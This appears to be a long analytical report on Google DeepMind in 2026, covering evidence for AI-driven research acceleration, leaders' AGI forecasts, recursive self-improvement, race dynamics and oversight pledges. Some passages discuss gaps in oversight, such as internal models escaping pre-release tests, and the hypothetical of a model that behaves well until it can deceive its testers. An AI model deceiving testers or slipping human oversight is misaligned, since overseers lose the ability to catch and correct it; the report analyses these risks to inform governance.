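The two accounts cover different periods, since the October report came out before Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, but it seems unlikely that self-improvement took off in between. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Google announced Carbon on 28 October, only 15 days after Argon's launch. The bets that Kavukcuoglu described date from about May, so most of the work behind the later models must have happened during the months when Google was finding no significant acceleration. Even if research sped up sharply in October, the results would hardly have had time to reach a finished product.

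The accounts also use different measures. Google's index tracks how capable the models are, while Kavukcuoglu was talking partly about how often they come out. Four releases in five weeks is fast, but the four models belong to one generation and differ mostly in how they balance speed, depth and price. They also followed more than seven months without a new model above the Flash class. A company can release models more often by organising its work better, even if its research is no faster.

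A more interesting possibility is that AI has become a major factor in progress without making progress faster. For example, a laboratory might once have gained 10 points a year on its index from human work alone. If good ideas then became harder to find, its researchers might manage only 6 points on their own, but AI could add another 4, and the index would still rise by 10 points a year. The head of the laboratory could truthfully call AI a major factor in its gains while the safety team truthfully reported no acceleration. If this is what happened at Google, AI has contributed a lot despite the steady index, but we can't tell from Google's results how fast progress would have been without it.

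Kavukcuoglu may also mean only a partial loop, which everything on Faisal's list would fit. People outside Google also disagree about how to describe this. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues found that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

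Finally, something may really have changed, and Google's next safety report could show it. If Carbon, Neon and their successors score increasingly far above the old trend, by more than their extra computing power can explain, Kavukcuoglu will have spoken ahead of the evidence rather than imprecisely. Outside scores don't help settle this yet, because the Artificial Analysis index changed versions between the two models' tests. Franzen reports that Carbon scored 59, compared with Argon's 53 a month earlier, but GPT-6 Astra's score also rose from 53 to 57, although it was the same model. Carbon was therefore 2 points ahead of Astra, while Argon had been level with it.

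Both accounts come from people with something to gain. Kavukcuoglu spoke a month after Alphabet lost about half a trillion dollars of its market value in a day, when investors reacted badly to its plan to spend $205 billion on AI this year. A story about AI that improves itself makes that spending look wiser. In the safety report, the company had the opposite incentive, because a finding of substantial acceleration would bring new obligations under Google's own framework. Still, only the report gives figures and a definite claim that later results could contradict. Most likely, AI now does a great deal of the work at Google DeepMind, which counts as self-improvement in a loose sense, but it had not clearly changed the rate of progress by the autumn of 2026.

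### What an outside auditor would need

Outsiders can check for acceleration only in what laboratories make public. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for changes in trend in several records of discovery, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. It found that the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat. It found no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of optimisations, the kind of result that AlphaEvolve produces for Google's computing. This agrees with Google's own finding, but laboratories may well keep their most useful optimisations secret.

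An auditor with access to Google DeepMind could do much better. The auditor could start with the index, examining its tests, their weights, every model's scores and the uncertainty in each score. Tests that the best models have nearly mastered can hide an acceleration, because a score can't go above 100 per cent. The auditor would also want to know whether Google chose the trend line before or after seeing Argon's score.

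An auditor could check the explanation for Argon by working out how much of the extra score came from computing power. Suppose tenfold more computing normally adds 10 points, and a model scores 4 points above the trend. If its developers used 2.5 times as much computing as the trend would suggest, that would add 10 × log₁₀(2.5), or about 4 points, which accounts for the whole difference. If they used only 1.5 times as much, computing would explain about 1.8 points. The other 2.2 would have to come from better organisation, better human ideas or AI, and the auditor would need project records to tell these apart.

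Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated, or the consequences of that automation. One measure they propose is capital's share of spending on AI research. If AI were replacing researchers, a laboratory should spend more of its budget on chips and less on salaries, even while its models kept improving at the usual rate. A rising share wouldn't be conclusive, since it also rises when chips get more expensive, but it could reveal the kind of hidden contribution described above.

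Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can keep up with overseeing it. A single index of progress can't show either. At Google, an auditor could compare how much AI has changed the output of safety teams and capability teams, and check how carefully people review AI-written code now that there is so much of it. If engineers approve changes in half the time they used to, the code may be better, or they may have stopped reading it closely.

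None of these figures would show how fast Google DeepMind would have progressed without AI. The best test would be a randomised comparison like the one that would suit the AI co-scientist. Some teams would use AI agents freely, others would use only the tools available in 2024, and both groups would have the same number of chips. But a company facing close competition might not want to slow down half its teams. A less disruptive version could vary access for only a few weeks at a time, though it would miss benefits that take longer to appear.

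The framework calls for a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external release. Google says its wider process runs throughout development, but a model could in principle help researchers for months before that full assessment. Most risks become dangerous at public release, but a self-improvement loop depends on internal use. An auditor would therefore need access to the models Google's researchers are using now and a record of what those models have been allowed to do.

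## How soon its leaders expect AGI

In October 2026, Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away. For years he had given later dates than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. But they don't all mean the same thing by AGI. In Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says that people who give him very different dates often define AGI differently, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

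### Hassabis's forecasts

Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In 2023 he thought AGI would take five to ten years, according to inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous web page. In 2025 he told the newsletter Big Technology that he expected it in five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

His estimates of the time left until AGI got shorter in 2026. The April, June and October figures below come from *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) by The Paper, a Chinese news site, and the May figure comes from Mentat's *The Einstein test*.

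- April: a very good chance of AGI within five years, with computing power as the biggest bottleneck.
- May: "around 2030, plus or minus a year".
- June: three to five years, with an error of no more than a year.
- October: two to three years.

Hassabis's estimate has shortened from five to ten years to two to three, but the earliest date it implies is about the same. Five to ten years from 2023 is 2028 to 2033, and two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029, so he has mostly dropped the later years. The change since 2025 is bigger, because five to ten years then meant 2030 to 2035.

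Hassabis doesn't seem to have lowered his standard for AGI to get an earlier date. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his October definition a little more loosely, as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, but also reports that he wants a very hard test for AGI. *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that he still expects AGI to differ from current models in reasoning consistently and having original ideas.

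The Paper presents progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis runs, as one basis for the new date. The company raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to start its first human trial by the end of 2026. This is weak evidence about AGI, because a drug can reach a first trial without any system being good at everything people do.

### Could an AI discover general relativity?

Hassabis described the test in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. If it could, he said, that would be AGI. Mentat describes another version, in which the training data stops before 1905 and the system has to work out special relativity. Hassabis said current systems "clearly can't" do this.

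The 1911 version gives the system a good start. By then Einstein had published special relativity and realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Mathematicians had also developed calculus for curved spaces. The system would still have to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations for it, which took Einstein four more years.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis distinguishes between proving other people's conjectures and inventing new ones. AI can play Go at world-champion level, he says, but "could a system invent Go?" The famous proofs of 2026 did not require that kind of originality. Mathematicians had posed the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, long before AI agents solved it.

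The test would be hard to run fairly. Old books often survive in later editions, where one modern footnote could reveal the answer. Far less text exists from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might also fail for lack of data. Mentat reports that a hobbyist has already run the 1905 version, but a hobbyist can't afford anything like the computing behind Gemini, so a failure on that scale would be weak evidence of what a large laboratory could do.

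The questions would also have to avoid hints, since telling the system that something is wrong with Newton's theory of gravity would give it part of the discovery. If the system wrote a million theories and one was Einstein's, modern physicists would recognise it at once, but nobody could have done so in 1911. The system should therefore have to choose its best theory itself and propose measurements that could prove it wrong.

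Even a fair pass wouldn't show that a system was general, because it might discover general relativity and still be unable to learn an office job. A failure wouldn't rule out general intelligence either, since almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed, and we don't usually conclude that those people lacked it. This is a good test of exceptional discovery, but Hassabis's definition also requires consistent ability across all cognitive tasks, which would need other tests.

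### Legg's even odds

Legg splits AGI into two levels. Minimal AGI can do at least the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI can achieve everything that human minds have achieved, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

Minimal AGI does not require exceptional achievement or an economy already transformed by AI. It also does not require physical work, and Legg expects plumbers to keep their jobs for some time after AI can do much of what lawyers and programmers do.

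Legg's standard for AGI is still harder to meet than it sounds, because it allows no gaps. He would first test a system on thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and failing any of them would disqualify it. If it passed them all, a team with full access to its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary cognitive task it couldn't do. In December 2025 he thought such failures were still easy to find. A model might misjudge which of two cars was bigger if one was further away, or miscount the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

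Legg has held roughly the same forecast since before DeepMind existed. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from December 2009, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his distribution, and he was 90 per cent sure it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent, and he repeated that figure in December 2025. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

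On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

This is a much bigger change than it looks, because most of the time had already run out. Patel quotes a 2011 post in which Legg called his forecast a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. Counting from the start of 2012, its peak was 13 years away and its mean 16. For a log-normal distribution,

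mean / peak = e^(1.5σ²) and median = mean × e^(−σ²/2)

The first equation gives a spread, σ, of about 0.37, and the second gives a median of 14.9 years, or around the end of 2026. By late November 2026, about half of the distribution covered dates that had already passed without AGI. Given that, the distribution implies about a 15 per cent chance of AGI in the 13 months to the end of 2027, less than a quarter of Legg's new figure.

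Hassabis's definition of AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to Legg's minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's gap of three to six years would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis now says late 2028 or 2029. The two founders seem to disagree by several years, and Hassabis, who used to sound more cautious, is now the more optimistic. Legg may also have moved his date for full AGI earlier since December 2025.

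### A date for self-improvement

Google DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba both said on a panel in Berkeley at the start of August 2026 that recursive self-improvement could come in 2027 or 2028, as 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管* (2026) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The article describes true recursive self-improvement as a model redesigning its whole architecture and developing an entirely new model on its own, in a closed or nearly closed loop.

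Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, was vaguer at the same event. He said it would most likely come within the next few years, but that current technology was far from that stage. Models could already help design parts of other models, which he compared to using a steam engine to make the next one.

The article calls self-improvement the milestone that follows AGI, yet two months after Vinyals gave his date for it, Hassabis gave a slightly later date for AGI. The two dates could both be right, because AI could automate AI research while remaining poor at other things. But a closed loop in 2027 would need very rapid change, since in October 2026 Google still found no significant acceleration of its AI research.

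Kavukcuoglu has apparently not given a public date for either AGI or a closed loop.

### Are rival laboratories still more optimistic?

The clearest dated forecasts from DeepMind's rivals come from early 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought AGI would probably arrive before the end of President Trump's term, which runs to January 2029.

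| Speaker | Date of forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all things | 2026–2027 |
| Altman | Early 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| Hassabis | 2025 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035 |
| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Vinyals and Zaremba | August 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | 2027 or 2028 |
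| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028–late 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

In 2025, Hassabis's earliest date for AGI was about three years after Amodei's latest. By October 2026, the gap was about one year, and Hassabis's range overlapped with Altman's. Researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave the same dates for self-improvement on the same stage.

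Different definitions could account for the remaining year. Amodei's description uses "almost" twice, which allows for some weak areas, while Hassabis also requires consistency and original discovery. Legg's forecast is better evidence that some difference in outlook remains. He gives a 65 per cent chance that a system that only has to match ordinary people will exist by the end of 2027, while Amodei expected one that beats nearly everyone by then.

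By mid-2026, rival labs were mostly describing the present instead of giving dates. Axios quoted Altman as saying in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning roughly the point where machines begin to speed up their own development. Hassabis said we were in its "foothills". Anthropic said that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Hassabis's wording is the most cautious of the three, but it is a metaphor and gives no date that can be checked.

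Third-party summaries can make the dates look more comparable than they are. The inhumain scorecard lists Altman as saying in September 2024 that AGI was a few thousand days away, but his essay was about superintelligence, which would be far more capable than AGI.

### How much the forecasts are worth

Leaders of AI laboratories have recently forecast AI progress better than their critics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge, but many of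 the results are easy to check. For example, AI solved a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in 2026, while the median researcher in a late-2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected this in about 2054.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer but was still too cautious. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The panel's forecasts also fell far short of laboratory leaders' claims about superintelligence, but that gap is weaker evidence against the leaders now than when the panel reported.

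Bold forecasts with firm deadlines have done badly, though. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This fits Todd's finding fairly well, since a forecast can miss its deadline and still get the direction right. Google, for example, said that AI was writing 75 per cent of its new code by April 2026.

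If Todd's rule held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or roughly 2028 to 2035. That is far from certain, because the rule comes from short forecasts, many of them about tests and revenue. AGI in the sense that Hassabis and Legg use also requires AI to overcome its last weaknesses, and progress on the average test may be a poor guide to progress on those.

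Legg's record is good on the broad trend and mixed on details. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. The fastest machine in 2020 managed less than half of that on the standard test, and none reached the target until 2022. He also expected neural networks that model the world to do the job of the brain's cortex within about ten years, although the designs he listed were older than the Transformer. He told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, when he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially, which would favor algorithms that could use more of both. He correctly predicted that models in the 2020s would learn from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

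Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the 2009 post, thought Legg's 90 per cent range was far too narrow given that other capable people disagreed with him. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and computing trends closely, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman's objection still has some force, because a correct guess about computing doesn't show that the remaining problems will be solved on schedule. A single outcome also can't show that a 50 per cent forecast was wrong, and Legg joked to Patel that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, when he had only said 50 per cent.

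He made the original forecast before he had a company to promote, but the newer statements come from people with much more at stake. Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's spending, and said that AI revenue could not yet support it. An early date for AGI helps justify that spending. OpenAI and Anthropic have long needed outside investors, while Google could pay for research from its profits. This may be one reason its leaders once felt free to give later dates. The difference matters less now that Google's shareholders are also worried about the cost.

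Hassabis's and Legg's reasons for caution are more useful than their dates, because outsiders can watch whether the weaknesses disappear. Both point to continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training. In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis called learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI. Legg told Patel in 2023 that models lacked episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. Models could hold information in a prompt or absorb it slowly through training, but had nothing in between. He thought the solution would need a new design, not just a bigger model, and saw no serious obstacles. In December 2025 he still listed continual learning among the main things models did badly, and still saw no fundamental obstacle.

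## What its leaders have said about self-improvement loops and races

Hassabis warned about self-improving AI in the same years that his laboratory was trying to build it. He gave one of his fullest accounts of the subject at Davos on 20 January 2026, in a public conversation with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both men used "closing the loop" to mean AI that builds its own successors. The World Economic Forum, which hosted the event, uses the phrase more loosely in its introduction to the recording, to mean an AI system that acts, observes the result and adapts.

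### Can the loop close without people?

Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether "this self-improvement loop that we're all working on" could close without a human in it. He thought it was possible but called full closure "an unknown".

He expected it to work first in coding and mathematics, because developers can check the output quickly. In natural science, checking an answer may take an experiment, and he thought inventing a theory would be even harder to automate. He also counts robotics as part of AGI, so some loops will include physical machines, which may limit how fast they can go.

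Amodei mentioned physical limits too, such as chip manufacture and model training time, but he found it hard to see how the process could take more than a few years. They disagreed mainly about whether the loop or AGI comes first. Amodei sees the loop as the way to reach AGI, because models that are good at coding and AI research speed up work on the next model. Hassabis said that in messier fields "you may need AGI itself" before the loop can close.

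How much AI can speed up AI research depends a lot on whether that research is more like coding or more like natural science. Tuning a kernel is like coding, but choosing which idea to test in a large training run is closer to natural science. The evidence seems to support Hassabis's view for now, because Google found no significant acceleration in its AI research even though AI was writing most of his laboratory's code by October 2026.

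Hassabis also asked how much of natural science could be solved with engineering and mathematics. If simulations could replace most experiments, a closed loop in software would soon speed up chemistry and chip-making as well.

Hassabis told the Davos audience that self-improving systems carried risks, but the chair postponed discussion of them. In July 2026, he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that people would need strong safeguards to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". He was confident that researchers could solve the technical problems, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and he said the field was not doing so.

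The essay doesn't explain how people might lose control or how bad that would be. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* that a reader could easily think Hassabis was worried about jobs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in the same post, objects to the essay's remark that experts disagree. Soares says they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5 per cent or at least 50 per cent.

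Hassabis was more specific about nearer dangers in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026). He called current AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, open-source models that no government could control might have the same cyber abilities, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. He said the big laboratories' future models would be dangerous too.

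### From a one-sentence warning to a standards body

In May 2023, Hassabis and Legg, along with Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He suggested starting with something like the UN's climate panel. He said it could later be followed by an international centre for safety research modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps one day by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

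At Davos, Hassabis called for international minimum safety standards for deploying AI. He also said it might be good to go slightly slower than even he was predicting, "so that we can get this right societally", but that this would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timetable to his own. When the chair told Amodei that he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace and that a joint slowdown would be very hard to enforce. If America stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

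According to the session summary in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis argued that safety problems are solvable with enough time and collaboration, but that a fragmented race makes them more dangerous.

The July essay turned this into a proposal. Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds and a federal agency oversees. Laboratories would at first voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country but would exempt less capable ones. Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be running by the end of 2026.

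He also writes in the essay that if the situation became serious enough, the body could take stronger measures, including "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". So he would favour a slowdown if the leading laboratories did it together, but he doesn't say what evidence would make it necessary or who would decide.

Testing before release would not slow development much by itself. If every model came out 30 days later, the time between models would stay the same, and researchers could use the unreleased model to help build the next one during the tests. Eli Tyre, quoted by Mowshowitz, asks whether a company would escape the scheme altogether if it never released its best model and used it only to build stronger ones. This is probably the proposal's biggest gap for self-improvement, since the loop runs inside the laboratory. Google's own framework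 has a similar weakness, because it requires the full assessment only before a model's first external release.

Aaron Scher, another critic in the post, doubts that such a body could verify and enforce a slowdown, and wants an international treaty instead. Mowshowitz is kinder, calling the proposal an improvement but also "the least you could do".

In September 2026 Hassabis joined Altman and Elon Musk in backing Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*. The article is suspicious of this sudden agreement, arguing that the hacking incident that prompted the alarm involved a badly trained model, not one that was too clever. It also questions whether the companies were trying to reduce risk or contain bad publicity.

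A month later Hassabis sounded more cautious about legislation. According to The Paper, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that rushing to make laws before people understand a technology almost inevitably produces the wrong rules, which are worse than none. This is consistent with the July proposal, which starts with voluntary tests. But in July he had also written that progress was outpacing understanding and that AGI was a few years away. If lawmakers have to wait until they understand the technology, AGI may arrive before they can legislate.

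### Investment and oversight

In August 2026 Sekhon, the strategy chief, argued that the main investment case for the industry's spending was recursive self-improvement, though he thought current systems were far from it. He reportedly called this spending the biggest scientific bet in the history of civilisation, larger than the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project. He thought it would be unwise to bet against self-improvement, but warned that the industry could hit an "air pocket" if revenue took too long to catch up with spending.

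Sekhon also talked about danger, mostly from misuse. He said the world was very close to the point where someone could design a virus by describing it to a model in ordinary language, and he wanted stricter licensing and tracking of biological materials. Hassabis stressed that people need time to make self-improvement safe, while Sekhon presented self-improvement as the reason to spend about $200 billion in a year. Google can hold both views, but investors who have paid for a closed loop will not want to wait long for it.

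Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* in November that he still wanted Google to be the first to achieve AGI, according to 羅敏庭 (2026) in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*. He also said Google would not completely withdraw human oversight, in order to keep systems that surpass human ability from getting out of control. Faisal words this pledge more strongly, writing that Google will "never fully drop" human oversight.

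This pledge would be very hard to break. In October, about 88 per cent of the laboratory's code changes needed repeated human guidance or a human contribution. If that fell to 1 per cent, or if people only approved the finished model, Google could still say it had not fully dropped oversight. A more useful promise would name the decisions that AI may not make, such as starting a large training run, and guarantee the people in charge enough time to understand what they are approving.

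### What the 2025 safety paper assumes

The laboratory set out its technical position in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Legg. The paper describes how to prepare for AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The team considered such AI plausible by 2030.

It also treats accelerating improvement as plausible. Automated research could make AI systems more efficient and more numerous, and they could then do still more research. The team doesn't predict that this will happen, but plans for it because it would leave people very little time to notice and fix problems. The team therefore favours safety measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods, and expects AI to take over more of the safety work.

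The plan also depends on what the paper calls approximate continuity, the assumption that general ability will not jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be fast. Suppose every tenfold increase in inputs brings one step in ability. If inputs grow tenfold each year, a laboratory has a year to study each step before the next. If AI research speeds up until inputs grow tenfold each month, the steps are no bigger, but the laboratory has only a month to study each one.

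The assumption lets the team test safety methods on today's models and improve them as models get better, without needing a method that works for an arbitrarily powerful AI. This approach is sensible, and the record of AI progress mostly supports the assumption. But danger could still rise suddenly while ability grows steadily, because a model might behave well until a small improvement makes it capable of deceiving its testers. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg also co-wrote, presents continuity as less certain and says a sudden jump through self-improvement can't be ruled out.

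AI can speed up some safety research, but people will still need time to understand the results and decide what to do. If each step took a month, a laboratory might have to choose between trusting its AI's safety work and stopping. The paper also concentrates on misuse and on AI that acts against its developers' intentions, and sets aside what it calls structural risks, which arise from the incentives of many people and organisations and which no single developer can fix. Races are one such risk, so the laboratory's most detailed safety plan does not cover the problem Hassabis has stressed most.

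### How the company has behaved

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Critics said the card lacked detail. In August 2025, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, in *TIME*, reported on an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The signatories said Google had broken commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to be open about their safety assessments. Google replied that the March version was experimental, that it was keeping its commitments, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

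The report on Gemini 4 Argon was a clear improvement. Google published it within about two weeks of the model's launch, and outsiders can compare the report's finding on AI-driven research with later results.

Google's pace of releases doesn't suggest that it is trying to slow down. It launched four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, starting about a month after Hassabis backed the call for a slowdown. Its earlier releases had been late, but apparently not out of caution. Nolan reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three deadlines, and three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding ability. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because "you have this feeling that you need to catch up". Google told Nolan the field was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who were excited about their work. It acknowledged that its models needed to get better at coding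 and said its teams were working on it.

The same pressure affects who can act on the warnings. Hassabis gave up daily control of the laboratory three weeks after publishing his essay. One engineer told Nolan that the company had already been gradually moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. A Google spokesperson described his new job as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy.

Google made a firmer promise in 2018, when it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that wording in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

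Alex Turner, a co-author of the 2025 safety paper, resigned in June over the deal. He says that Hassabis told him to send his proposal for a review body to two senior policy staff, who let it lapse. According to Turner, Hassabis says the lab's principles have not changed, although Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the weapons pledge. Andreas Kirsch, another Google DeepMind researcher, quotes Hassabis as once saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures."

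This dispute is a reason to be wary of a vaguer promise to keep people in charge, although it was not about self-improvement, and OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed similar deals. A company could refuse, but only with serious consequences. When Anthropic refused to drop its own restrictions, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

### Sincere but constrained, or cheap?

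Hassabis's record supports the view that he sincerely wants a slowdown. He has been asking for international safety work since at least 2023, and his July proposal would let outsiders keep Google's products off the American market. Someone who really wanted a slowdown could reasonably keep building while pressing for everyone to slow down together, because a laboratory that pauses alone can delay the frontier by at most the length of its own lead. Google was behind in August 2026, so a pause would have delayed the frontier by almost nothing. It would also have badly hurt the company and given its safety researchers less influence over the most capable models.

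A critic can reply that nothing Hassabis has asked for has yet put any burden on Google. Testing would begin as voluntary, and the essay sets no trigger for a slowdown. Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists his rivals Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised the idea, and companies rarely praise a rule they expect to hurt them. Hassabis himself told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". By issuing warnings, the company also tells investors and customers that the technology is extremely powerful, and helps itself look like the responsible one to trust with it. Mowshowitz warns that calls for others to act, with no consequences attached, risk becoming "only cheap talk".

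Hassabis probably means what he says. His warnings have been too consistent and began too early to be just a response to this year's bad publicity. But Google benefits from them whether or not he means them, and he no longer runs the laboratory day to day. The company's actions are therefore much better evidence than how worried he sounds.

A conditional promise would be a good test of whether competition is all that keeps Google from slowing down. Google could publicly commit to pausing a particular kind of work, such as letting AI agents run large training experiments, if named rivals agreed to do the same and accepted inspection. It would give up little if the rivals refused, and it would not fall behind them if they agreed. Google should therefore be glad to make the promise if competition is the only obstacle, and a refusal would suggest that it wants to win the race.

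Google could also say in advance what measurement would make it stop development. Its framework lets development continue even after a model passes a threshold. Letting outside testers examine models before Google's own researchers use them widely would address the gap Tyre pointed out.

Another test may come from the design of the models. In an essay published by the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must keep AI reasoning in a form people can read, so that they can watch for deception. Hassabis recommends this too in his essay. If researchers find a design that performs better but reasons in a form nobody can read, Google will have to give up either some performance or some oversight.

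*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Google's rival Anthropic has acted unilaterally to pace its work. *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (字母榜, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each halted development of some frontier models. If those halts last and cover important work, it will be harder for Google to argue that competition leaves it no choice.
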